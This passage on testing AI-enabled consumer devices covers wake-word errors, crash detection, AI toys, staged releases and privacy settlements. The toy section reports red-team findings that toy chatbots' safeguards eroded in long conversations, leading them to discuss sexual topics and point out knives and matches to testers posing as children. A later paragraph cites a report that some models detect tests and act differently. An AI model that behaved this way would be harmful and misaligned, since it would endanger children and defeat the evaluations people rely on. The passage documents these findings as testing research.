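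When researchers have tested whether failures are independent, they have often found that they are not. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. A muffled "yes" in a film may be difficult for both the speech recogniser and the voice check.

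### Proving that the door can't open

Testers can run fewer tests if they first prove that some inputs cannot cause a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof with testing in this way. In its example, a small safety monitor receives a number, and a solver (software that checks logical statements) proves that the monitor can fail only if the number is 50 or more. Smaller numbers make up 99.43% of the inputs in use, so the tester samples only the remaining 0.57%, where each run provides about 176 times as much information as a run on an ordinary input.

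The kitchen speaker could use a similar division. Suppose a small program controls the lock and ignores voice commands except in the minute after someone presses the doorbell. If engineers can prove that the program always does this, no film can open the door by voice at any other time. If those minutes contain one-thousandth of the speech that speakers hear, the manufacturer needs 120,000 clean hours of speech from those minutes instead of 120 million hours of all speech. With 1,000 speakers running at once, the test takes five days.

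This calculation depends on knowing how often people press the doorbell and then talk near the speaker. If they actually do so in one hour out of 100, the same test supports only a claim of ten unlockings a day. The proof must also cover every route to the lock, including a spoken "Good Night" routine or a phone app that the assistant can operate. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a description of a product, which may differ from the product.

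Ray and Thakkar's tool works on programs with whole-number inputs and simple arithmetic, so it can't prove that a speech recogniser will never mistake "lock" for "unlock". That is a reason to keep the program that controls the lock small and separate from the recogniser. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing critical systems from the start so that engineers can verify them formally and model their reliability with few interacting parts.

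If engineers can prove that voice software has no way to send an unlock command, they need no test hours to show that it won't send one by mistake, but owners then can't unlock by voice.

### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations apply to one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testers to use the same version throughout for the results to support a reliability claim. This severely limits testing of a speaker that is updated every month, because 1,000 speakers can process at most 720,000 hours of speech in 30 days. Even if no unlocking occurs in those hours, the upper bound is still 167 unlockings a day across the fleet.

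Programmers can often change one function in conventional software and leave the rest alone, but retraining a speech model changes many of its internal numbers at once. Its response to almost any sound could change, including sounds that the previous version handled correctly for years. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix could increase the failure rate without limit, and that engineers can only gain confidence in a fix by running the software for a long time afterwards.

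The old evidence still has some value if engineers can justify a link between the versions. Suppose the previous version has an excellent record, and engineers estimate from experience that one update in 100 introduces a fault that opens a door once in 100,000 hours. Before any new testing, the fleet has a 1% chance of 400 extra unlockings a day. After 300,000 clean hours on the new version, the chance of such a fault falls to about 0.05%. But the 1% has to come from records of earlier updates, and a switch to a different kind of model may be much more likely to introduce a fault.

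Zhao and colleagues formalise this reasoning by jointly modelling beliefs about the failure rates before and after a change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) surveys later work in which researchers use the old version's safe record to support claims about the new one. Some of these methods assume that the change is an improvement, which is often what the manufacturer is trying to show.

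Regression tests recover part of the lost evidence. Engineers replay a stored collection of recordings after each update, including every sound that caused a mistake in the past. This shows whether old faults have returned. They can also run the old and new versions side by side and compare the actions. A mistake that only the new version makes has to appear as a disagreement, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

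People then need to review only the disagreements. But the rule of three applies to disagreements as well. If two versions agree throughout 10,000 hours, they could still disagree as often as 0.0003 times an hour, and in the worst case every disagreement is a door opened by mistake. The fleet could again have 12,000 new mistakes a day. To recover the evidence from 120 million hours of testing, the manufacturer would have to keep and replay all 120 million hours.

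Stored recordings also become less useful as tests as engineers use them. If a phrase from a cooking programme opened the door and the engineers retrained the model on that phrase, a replay without errors shows that the model learned it, but gives little evidence of how the device will respond to the next cooking programme. A manufacturer can keep some recordings away from the people who train the model, but these too become a weaker test of how the device handles new speech each time a failure on them leads to a change.

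Separating the lock program limits how much testing an update requires. If an update changes the speech model but not the lock program or any route to it, the proof about the doorbell still holds, and the manufacturer has to repeat only the five days of testing with speech from the minute after a ring.

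## Why test conditions differ from homes

A clean test limits the failure rate in homes only if the test sounds are a fair sample of what people's speakers pick up. No manufacturer has such a sample, for four reasons:

- Homes contain inputs that nobody put in the test.
- The test contains the right inputs in the wrong proportions.
- The world changes after release, with new advertisements, names and programmes.
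- Other devices react to the product, and so do its users.

### Missing inputs and wrong proportions

Wrong proportions are the easiest difference to correct. Suppose the maker of the kitchen speaker tests it on 80% conversation and 20% television, and it wakes by mistake 0.05 times an hour during conversation and 0.4 times an hour during television. The speaker averages 0.12 false wakes an hour in the test. In a home with 40% conversation and 60% television, it will average 0.26. If the testers kept separate counts for each sound and know the operational profile, they can calculate the home rate without running another test.

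A rare harm leaves them no counts to adjust, because the test recorded no failures at all. They can still correct the rule of three. In the worst case, every failure happens in the condition that the test neglected most, so for *n* clean hours

95% upper bound = (3 ÷ *n*) × the largest value of (share in use ÷ share in test)

If children's speech fills 1% of a 10,000-hour test but 10% of the hours in homes, the upper bound rises from 0.0003 to 0.003 unlockings an hour. For ten million speakers, the upper bound is then 120,000 unlockings a day instead of 12,000.

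For an input missing from the test, such as a parrot saying the wake word, the formula divides by zero and gives no upper bound. Testers can find inputs that are present in the wrong proportion by comparing their recordings with a survey of homes, but they may never discover an input that appears in neither.

### A world that changes and reacts

A test before release can't include sounds that don't exist yet, such as a later advertisement or a new television series whose heroine is called Alexa. Even a perfect sample of today's sounds therefore becomes less accurate over time. Google's block on a Burger King advertisement was outdated within hours, because Burger King re-voiced the advertisement.

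The fourth cause is that devices can affect one another, which would be true even if the world's sounds stayed the same. Meta's rehearsal succeeded partly because so few other glasses were in the building. At home, one speaker may read out a news item that wakes another in the next room. A recording can't reproduce this, because it plays the same way whatever the device does.

People change their behaviour too. If a smart speaker often mishears someone, they may start to shout, rename the lamps or give up. When a user stops asking it to call Siobhan because it never recognises the name, there are fewer failures even though the software hasn't improved. If users get into the habit of saying "yes" whenever the speaker asks them to confirm a request, the confirmation step catches fewer mistakes than it did in a two-week trial.

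### Estimating what a test has not found

Testers can estimate how much they have missed by counting the things they saw only once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked on German ciphers during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen once ÷ number of observations

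Suppose a tester collects 1,000 false wake-ups and groups them by the phrase that caused them. If 40 phrases appear only once, the chance that the next false wake-up comes from a new phrase is about 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. This is because any of the 1,000 could have arrived last, and it would have been new only if its phrase appeared nowhere else in the collection, which is true of 40 of them.

The 4% is a share of false wake-ups, so about 160,000 of the four million daily false wake-ups in the earlier fleet example would come from phrases the tester never recorded. The estimate does not cover what those phrases would cause the device to do, such as play a song or open a door.

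The estimate depends on how many phrases are seen only once, and that count is easy to distort. Both laboratories that measured false wake-ups in 2019 and 2020 played their audio twice. A phrase that occurs once in the recordings but wakes the speaker in both plays would count as seen twice, which would make the estimate too low. The count also depends on how the tester groups phrases. If all phrases that sound like "Alexa" go into one group, most of the phrases seen only once disappear and the estimate falls, even though the speaker behaves the same.

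Ecologists use a related calculation to predict how many new species a longer search would find. After two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet wanted to know how many new species another two years would add. For a second sample of the same size, the expected number of new kinds is the number seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. With 40 phrases seen once, 15 seen twice and 5 seen three times, a second test would reveal about 30 new phrases, if the remaining terms roughly cancel out. When the second sample is much larger than the first, the later terms grow and the estimate swings widely. This seriously limits the calculation's use here, because the fleet picks up as much speech in a day as 4,000 tests of 10,000 hours each.

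Both calculations assume that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose that after release, a tenth of false wake-ups come from advertisements and programmes that did not exist during the test. Those all involve new phrases, so the chance of a new phrase is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 100%, or 13.6%, and nobody could detect the increase from 4% using the 1,000 test results.

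### Crash detection on the ski slopes

In September 2022 Apple introduced crash detection on the iPhone 14 and its new watches. The software uses motion and other sensor readings to recognise a severe car crash, and it calls the emergency services unless the owner cancels. Apple said it had trained the software on more than a million hours of real-world driving and crash data. Roller-coaster riders soon set it off by accident, and skiers did the same once the ski season began.

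KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) reports that the 911 centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash notifications from the county's four ski areas during one weekend in mid-December. None involved an emergency. If a skier did not answer the return call, somebody had to go and look, and iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing* reports that ski patrollers did. Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) reports more than 70 calls for the Christmas weekend, which may be the same calls with a different date.

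Some of the skiers had fallen, but others had only stopped. Cowboy State Daily quotes an explanation that the device mistakes a chairlift ride for a car journey, and then the sudden stop at the bottom of the run for a crash. If this is right, the sensors worked correctly, and the software misclassified a pattern of movement that was rare or absent in its driving data.

Other places had fewer calls but also fewer people to answer them. Dispatchers in Utah received three to five crash alerts a day in early December, according to AppleInsider. In Cook County, Minnesota, where only one dispatcher works at a time, an official estimated that the false calls had taken nearly 30 hours of staff time, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. The sheriff of Grand County, Colorado, told The Colorado Sun that the calls were time-consuming but had not affected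 operations, because his dispatchers could often screen them without calling back.

A small test on the slopes would probably have revealed the problem. The New York Times' *‘My Watch Thinks I’m Dead’* (2023) describes tens of thousands of skiers arriving in Summit County on a single Sunday. If 20,000 people skied for five hours on each day of the December weekend, and one in ten had an affected device, the devices made one false call in about 280 hours of skiing. A tester who collected 1,000 hours of skiing data would then have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one false call. If half the skiers had such a device, the tester would have needed about 4,200 hours for nearly the same chance, still less than 1% of the time Apple spent on driving data. But even a hundred million hours of driving without a false call would not give an upper bound on the rate of false calls during skiing.

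That autumn, Apple told Summit County's sheriff that it had completed an update to reduce the calls. The 71 calls came after Apple released the first fix, iOS 16.1.2, at the end of November, though many skiers may not have installed it. Apple made further changes in watchOS 9.2 and, according to AppleInsider, in iOS 16.2. It also sent four employees to watch the Summit County dispatchers for a day. Android Authority reports that ski resorts put up signs asking visitors to update their devices or turn the feature off. In February 2023 it was still unclear whether the changes had reduced false calls, according to MacRumors (2023).

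Apple could have stopped most of the calls by raising the threshold, at the risk of missing a real crash. It said the feature had already helped save several lives. A dispatch supervisor in Utah asked skiers to leave it on, because someone might hit a tree and lie unconscious out of sight. She could be right even though none of the 71 calls was an emergency. By the rule of three, that result shows only that fewer than about 4% of such calls are genuine, and a dispatcher might well accept 25 false calls to find one injured skier.

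Dispatchers very rarely saw the problem with Android devices, according to Android Authority, although Android had offered crash detection for longer. Android makers may have used better data or a stricter threshold, or fewer skiers may have had the feature switched on. Judging which system was better would also require knowing how many crashes each one missed.

### Talking toys in long conversations

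The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tests toys every year before Christmas. For PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys that use language models to talk with children. One of them, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to be tested. The other three were Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio; and Miko 3, a small robot on wheels.

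Adult researchers talked to the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. Where a toy had an age setting, they often set it to five. They asked about mature topics early in a conversation and also in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour.

In short exchanges, the toys Kumma, Grok and Miko 3 all tended to avoid mature topics or refer the user to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. In longer exchanges Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced some that the researchers had not mentioned. Grok continued to refuse the topics its maker had blocked. Miko 3 normally retained nothing from one prompt to the next, so a long conversation amounted to a series of short ones. This probably makes it less engaging, but it prevents failures that develop over a long conversation.

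OpenAI had said three months earlier, in August 2025, that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation got longer. Total hours of testing are therefore a poor measure of a toymaker's coverage. A thousand five-minute chats and 83 one-hour chats both take about 83 hours. If a safeguard fails only after 20 minutes, the five-minute chats will never reveal the failure, but each one-hour chat includes 40 minutes in which it could appear. The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, so if the short chats produced no failures, the result would apply only to the first five minutes of a conversation.

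The researchers also came across two unintended inputs of the kind that affects speakers. One toy listened continuously and surprised them by joining a nearby conversation. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its name as "CS GO", an abbreviation for the title of a shooting game for users aged 17 and over. When one researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot explained how players of that game can dance. It misheard several researchers this way, including one who had already set up the feature that adapts the robot to a user's voice.

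Murray and colleagues describe their results as a sample of the toys' responses and acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to phrase some of the questions as they did. Their tests show what the toys can produce, but not how often a child would encounter it. However, the tests may have been too easy in one respect, because adults played the children and speech recognisers usually make more errors on children's voices.

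### What the makers did, and the tests of 2026

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its findings, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear. By December 2025 the bear was back on sale, and in PIRG's tests it no longer gave instructions for lighting matches or discussed sexual practices, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI had told PIRG that its policies require companies to keep minors safe and that it gives them tools for detecting harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers have to use those tools.

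The charity Common Sense Media tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, and found 27% of their responses unsuitable for children. That share depends on the questions the testers asked, so it doesn't predict how much unsuitable material a child would hear. Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, reports that Curio, which makes Grem, said it designs its products around parental control and had worked with an outside organisation on children's online safety. The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not respond to her.

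A producer for an Atlanta television station asked the Alilo Smart AI Bunny where the matches were, and it refused to help. When a reporter asked a similar question on another occasion, the toy suggested a kitchen drawer near the stove. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a toy will always refuse. If a toy answers a forbidden question one time in 20, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of getting a refusal, and would have to ask about 60 times to have a 95% chance of getting an answer. WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’* also reports that engineers from Miko's parent company said they had built the model in another robot, the Miko Mini, from scratch. Murray and colleagues had found that the company's website listed the model as "GPT", so a parent would have trouble finding out which model the robot uses.

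PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 edition. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards. A tester who starts every trial with a new toy would therefore miss that a younger child could continue a conversation in which an older sibling had already weakened the safeguards.

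Press accounts disagree about how many of the seven toys revealed where to find dangerous objects. Daily Voice mentions two, and ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* adds a third, the Ebloma ILY Yeti. Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*, citing PIRG's Maryland branch, says all seven did. The larger number may come from counting matches, bleach and batteries as well as knives.

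PIRG found improvements in Kumma and Miko 3. Parents can now turn off Miko's chatbot and keep its games and stories, and the robot no longer discourages users from leaving, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings of the panda and the bunny. Toy News Online's *Amazon Pulls AI-Powered Toys From Digital Shelves* (2026) reports that Amazon now requires manufacturers of AI toys to pass a screening before they can sell them. Amazon had earlier told Denver7 only that it had removed some products to review claims (*Are AI toys safe for kids?*).

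Some lawmakers are restricting AI toys without waiting for better tests. California has banned toys with built-in chatbots, and New York's legislature has passed a similar moratorium, according to The National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*. Toy News Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) describes California's restrictions as a pause on sales of such toys for children under 16, starting on 1 January 2027.

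### The case for better tests

The skiing and toy cases both suggest that manufacturers could find far more failures before release, because skiing is common and it is not unusual for a child to play with a toy for an hour. Engineers can choose from several methods to improve their tests.

In a home trial, volunteers use the device before it goes on sale. The sounds are real, their proportions are closer to those of ordinary use, and other devices and people can react. In a trial published in March 2026, University of Cambridge researchers watched young children and their parents play with Gabbo, another Curio toy. An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews called the study the first of its kind with an AI toy already on sale. Gabbo handled turn-taking so badly that misunderstandings interrupted the children's play, though it did not talk about drugs. Adults working through a list of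 forbidden topics had little chance of noticing the turn-taking problem.

Synthetic speech and simulated households cost less than a trial and can cover combinations it might miss, such as two speakers, a crying baby and a football match. Testers can also repeat the same simulated evening after each update. Phonetic search can supply phrases that sound like the wake word.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposes a way to predict failures that no test has yet produced. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and a question's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces a particular kind of unwanted answer. A question that the model has refused every time so far may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Researchers can often calculate such small values from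 the probabilities the model assigns to words.

The worst question in a set tends to be worse when the set is larger. Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a regular pattern in the extreme cases. They convert each question's elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each is. They then extend the line to forecast the highest score in a larger set.

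For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the worst one in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ or more and the worst one in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst question in 10,000 would then produce an unwanted answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A manufacturer could therefore predict unwanted answers at launch even if the test had produced none.

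The researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000 requests for information about dangerous substances, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In forecasts of this kind, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a large error for an engineer deciding whether to sell a lock, but such a forecast is still much more informative than a test result of zero.

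Jones and colleagues tested the method only on text models, but it might also work for wake words. Replaying a recording ten times and counting the activations already measures something like an elicitation probability, and a detector's scores show how close each sound came to waking the device. Someone would first have to check whether sounds follow the same pattern as text.

### The case that the gap will remain

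Sceptics can object that each of these methods draws on what people can collect or imagine before release. By the rule of three, a home trial with 1,000 households can miss any type of household that makes up less than about 0.3% of buyers, or up to about 30,000 homes in a fleet of ten million. Volunteers may also be more patient or more interested in technology than other customers. A month-long trial in spring would include no Christmas visitors.

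Simulations depend even more than other tests on what their designers think to include. A simulated household won't have a parrot, for example, unless someone adds one. Tests that use synthetic voices can also miss errors that real children's voices would reveal.

Forecasts of rare behaviour have the same limitation. Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real ones come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when this is false. They suggest that data from a small trial release could partly solve the problem, but note that it would not account for changes over time. They also checked their forecasts only up to 1,000 times the scale of the test. One day of the fleet's speech is 4,000 times as long as 10,000 hours of testing, and a year of it is more than a million times as long.

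Evaluations before deployment do not always predict how an AI system behaves in the real world, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (reported in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*). AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can also distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour. The review covers general-purpose AI, so this concern applies more to the language model in a toy or an assistant than to a small wake-word detector. A toy's model might respond differently to an adult's methodical questions than to a child's rambling ones.

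The two sides are partly arguing about different causes of failure. Where tests leave out some inputs or include them in the wrong proportions, the evidence favours better tests. A few thousand hours of testing on ski slopes would probably have shown Apple that skiing could set off false crash alerts. The consumer group PIRG tested only seven toys and found failures that their makers had missed or left in place. Two of the toys, Kumma and Miko 3, later improved, which suggests that makers can fix such failures once they know about them, although passing a repeat of PIRG's questions is weaker evidence than passing new ones.

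A better test doesn't help if nobody acts on the result. PIRG reported the Alilo bunny's explicit answers in 2025, and the toy was still giving them a year later. OpenAI had publicly warned about long conversations before any of PIRG's toy tests. In these cases the toymakers were either unwilling or unable to fix a known problem.

The sceptics have the stronger case on rare harms and on changes that happen after release. However careful it is, a test in May cannot include an advertisement that first appears in October. Home trials can reveal some of the ways users and other devices react, but not habits that take a year to form or products that other companies have yet to release. Jones and colleagues themselves propose repeating their forecasts after release on requests from actual users, so that the estimates can change as those users do.

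## Releasing in stages, monitoring and correcting faults

A manufacturer can limit the damage from whatever its tests missed by releasing software in stages, each of which is another test in real homes. For an update to the kitchen speaker, the stages might look like this, if each home produces four hours of speech a day:

| Stage | Homes | Length | Hours of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 500 | 25 days | 50,000 |
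| Small public group | 10,000 | 25 days | 1 million |
| First expansion | 100,000 | 25 days | 10 million |
| Second expansion | 1 million | 25 days | 100 million |
| Everyone | 10 million | No limit | 40 million a day |

Employees tolerate faults and can describe them in detail. But they are all adults, and many know which phrasings the speaker handles best, so trials in their homes are a poor guide to how well it responds to a five-year-old. The company can pick the 10,000 public homes at random for an update, but not for a new product, because the first users are the people who choose to buy it.

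A second random group can keep the old software for comparison. If unwanted orders rise in both groups in December, Christmas advertisements are a more likely cause than the update. The company also needs a way to restore the old version in homes that already have the new one, although this won't reverse what a device has already done, such as placing an order or opening a door.

### A stopping rule with numbers

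Before the first stage, the company should decide what would make it halt the release, such as more than 15 unwanted orders. When the launch date is close, people can easily find a reason not to count the order that exceeds the limit.

Suppose the old software places one unwanted order per 100,000 hours of speech, and the company has decided to tolerate that rate. It can then expect about ten unwanted orders during the 10,000-home stage. Its rule is to halt the release if there are more than 15. If the orders are independent, the Poisson formula gives the chance of a halt:

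| Rate with the new software | Expected orders | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 5% |
| Doubled | 20 | 84% |
| Tripled | 30 | 99.8% |

A limit of 12 would detect a doubled rate 96% of the time, but it would also halt 21% of updates that had not changed the rate.

Engineers can check the total every day without causing extra false halts, because the total never falls. Checking the daily average would cause extra false halts. The limit of 15 orders in 25 days is 0.6 a day, so a single order on the first day would exceed it, and there is a 33% chance of at least one order that day even if the software is unchanged.

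The company would halt the release at the first unwanted unlocking. Suppose these happen once in 10 million hours, as in the earlier example, which means four a day across ten million homes. The chance that no door has unlocked this way is 90% at the end of the 10,000-home stage, 33% at the end of the 100,000-home stage, and about one in 66,000 at the end of the million-home stage.

The small stage is therefore nearly useless for finding this fault, but releasing in stages still prevents harm. Suppose the company takes a week to hear about an opened door and withdraw the update. If 100,000 homes have the update, the chance of another unwanted unlocking that week is about one in four. If all ten million homes have it, the company should expect 28 more.

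The orders rule also depends on the company learning about the orders. If it hears about only half of them, a doubled rate produces about ten known orders, and the release continues 95% of the time. Repeated attempts also weaken the rule. A version with a doubled rate passes about one time in six, so if the company resubmits it three times with changes that don't affect the fault, the version has roughly an even chance of passing at least once.

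Unwanted orders may also come in clusters. In the fault-tree example, one television programme caused 150 orders in 100,000 homes. If it reached all 10,000 homes in the small public group, it would cause about 15, enough to trigger a halt when added to the usual ten. Engineers who looked only at the total might search the update for a fault that had been in the software for years. Checking when the orders were placed would lead them to the programme.

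The three public stages before full release take 75 days, so a company that updates its speakers every month would have several versions in progress at once. It would also need a faster route for urgent fixes, but a bad fix sent that way could reach every home before anyone notices.

### What the company can see from outside

Once the software is in people's homes, nobody stands beside the speaker with a notebook. The company has to infer mistakes from indirect signals, which all have innocent explanations:

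| Signal | Possible mistake | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone says "stop" or cancels a command | The speaker woke or acted wrongly | The user changed their mind |
| Someone repeats a request | The speaker misheard or ignored it | The user wants a second timer |
| Someone reverses an action by hand within seconds | The speaker switched the wrong lamp | Two people disagree about the light |
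| A customer complains or returns the speaker | A serious or persistent fault | A news story made people suspicious |
| Many speakers wake in the same second | A live broadcast triggered them | Many people set a timer when a match starts |

Signals that occur often, such as cancelled requests, can reveal small changes in common mistakes. Suppose 10,000 homes each make 20 requests a day for 25 days, and users normally cancel 2% of these five million requests, or 100,000. An increase to 2.1% would add 5,000 cancellations, far more than chance would explain. But 100 unwanted unlockings would be a disaster, and they would be too few to notice in that total. The company should therefore count dangerous actions separately and investigate each one.

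When many speakers wake at the same moment, it is a good sign that a live broadcast triggered them. The fleet's four million false wake-ups a day average about 46 a second, so 30,000 in one second would be unmistakable. A line in a streamed drama could also wake 30,000 speakers, but spread over a month as viewers reach that episode. This would add about 1,000 false wake-ups a day to the usual four million, with no peak.

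Some failures leave no signal. A speaker may wake in an empty room, or upload a few seconds of talk while nobody is looking at the indicator light. Someone who has fallen may call for help in a slurred voice that the detector doesn't recognize. The log then contains no activation, and the person may be unable to complain. A user who has given up on a command makes no more failed requests to count. The Portland couple learned about their recording only because the man who received it phoned them.

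A company has to look for silent failures instead of waiting for complaints. It can pay volunteers with impaired speech to make test calls at home, or ask a random sample of customers what went wrong last week. It can also compare the assistant's replies with the lock's status reports. That would catch cases where a speaker announces that it has locked a door but hasn't, and nobody would need to listen to a recording.

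### Recordings nobody meant to make

Many other faults are hard to identify without the audio. A log entry might show that a smart speaker woke at 8:14 p.m. and went back to standby two seconds later. An engineer usually needs to hear the recording to find out whether a user changed their mind or an actor on TV said something like the wake word. If it was a false wake-up, the recording contains speech that nobody meant to share.

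The company could keep recordings only from people who agree to it. If 2% of customers agreed, the whole fleet would still provide 800,000 hours of speech a day. The 10,000-home stage would provide only 20,000 hours, from 200 homes, and the company should expect 0.2 unwanted orders in that time. Requiring consent would therefore leave plenty of evidence after full release but very little during the earlier stage, when evidence would prevent the most harm. People who agree may also differ from those who don't, and an owner can't consent on behalf of visitors.

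Other methods need less audio. Software on the speaker can count activations by type and send only the totals, but this can't reveal a cause that nobody defined in advance. The company can also ask a user who cancels a command for permission to keep that recording, but this works only when the user noticed the mistake. A promise to delete every accidental recording is difficult to carry out, because a person or software must first identify which recordings are accidental.

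Until 2019, few users knew that people might listen to their recordings. That year, press reports revealed that workers for Amazon, Google and Apple reviewed samples of recordings from the companies' voice assistants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that some recordings from Siri's false wake-ups reached contractors, who heard private conversations and confidential dealings.

The companies then changed their rules. Apple suspended its review programme in August 2019 and resumed it only for users who opted in. It also said that its own employees would do the listening and would delete recordings of accidental activations. Google stopped including users' audio in human review unless they had confirmed that they agreed. Amazon let users opt out, which left the recordings of everyone who never opened the settings available for review.

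### The Apple and Google settlements

Lawsuits followed the reports within weeks. Users sued Google in July 2019 and Apple in August, and both cases ended in settlements:

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $95 million | $68 million |
| Who qualifies | US owners of Siri devices whose private communications Apple obtained or shared after an unintended activation | Buyers of Google-made devices; also users and household members recorded by mistake or whose recordings went to outside reviewers |
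| Admission of wrongdoing | None | None |
| Final approval | September 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Payments | Began in January 2026 | Awaiting a final judgment on 19 October 2026 |

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's amended order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), dated 22 September 2025, confirms that Apple's settlement was $95 million. Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) had already reported final approval on 4 September. Lowey, one of the users' law firms, gives the date as 16 October in *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, but may be referring to a later order. Apple denied every allegation, according to Axios' *How to claim part of Apple's $95 million Siri lawsuit settlement* (2025). Payments have since begun, according to 9to5Mac's *iPhone users begin to receive payouts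 from $95 million Siri privacy settlement*.

Google's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026) likewise bars treating the payment as an admission. Its term "False Accept" matches researchers' narrower definition of a false wake-up, so it would not cover a recording made because an actor said "OK Google" on television.

Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that users also objected to receiving advertisements after false accepts. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they claimed devices could activate to collect data for improving speech recognition, or in response to sounds such as breaking glass. The case never reached trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

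The size of the payments shows little about the harm. The National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT'LL BE 68 MILLION!* reports estimates of $18 to $56 for each buyer but only $2 to $10 for each person in the privacy group, which covers people with accidental recordings. The buyers had the stronger legal position because the court had allowed them to pursue their contract claims as a group but had refused to let the privacy group do the same. The lower payments reflect the risk that the privacy group would have recovered nothing.

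The 1.49 million claims in the Google case do not show how many false wake-ups occurred. Someone who bought a Google speaker could claim without showing that it had ever woken by mistake, and many people whose devices did record them may not have known or bothered to claim.

### Nest Protect and a recall by software

A company can sometimes correct a fault in products it has already sold without getting any of them back. The Nest Protect, a combined smoke and carbon monoxide alarm from 2013, let people temporarily silence some alerts by waving an arm near it, so they didn't have to climb on a chair when they burned toast. But movement near the alarm during a real fire could also trigger this feature and delay the alarm. The device couldn't tell whether a movement was meant as a command, which is also the problem in detecting device-directed speech.

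Nest found the fault during internal testing, according to Droid Life's *Nest Recalls 440,000 Smoke Detectors Due to Potential Hazard*, but the alarm had already been on sale for months. The company stopped selling it on 3 April 2014 and remotely switched off the wave feature on all connected alarms, Green Building Advisor reports. The official recall came on 21 May, almost seven weeks later.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) covers about 440,000 alarms that shipped with the wave feature on. The repair was an automatic update that disabled the feature. Owners of connected alarms only had to check in the app that the feature's button was off and greyed out. The Commission told other owners to connect their alarms immediately. The notice also lists a refund as a remedy.

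An update can reach most products in hours, whereas a conventional recall depends on owners hearing about it and sending something back. But an update can't reach a product that never goes online. The notice doesn't include the number of unconnected alarms, but if 5% were unconnected, 22,000 alarms still had the fault after the update. Their owners were also the hardest to warn, because Nest couldn't contact them through an account or app.

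Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or property damage. It was right not to wait for an injury, because the lack of reports was limited evidence that the alarms were safe. Suppose the alarms were in 200,000 homes for an average of ten weeks before the feature was turned off, and one home in 300 has a fire each year. There would then have been only about 128 fires in those homes. Even if owners would have reported every failure, by the rule of three the alarms could have failed to sound promptly in up to 2.3% of fires.

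Disabling the wave feature also made nuisance alarms harder to silence, and some people who can't easily silence an alarm remove its batteries or take it off the ceiling. The company accepted this risk and put the Protect back on sale for $99 without the feature.

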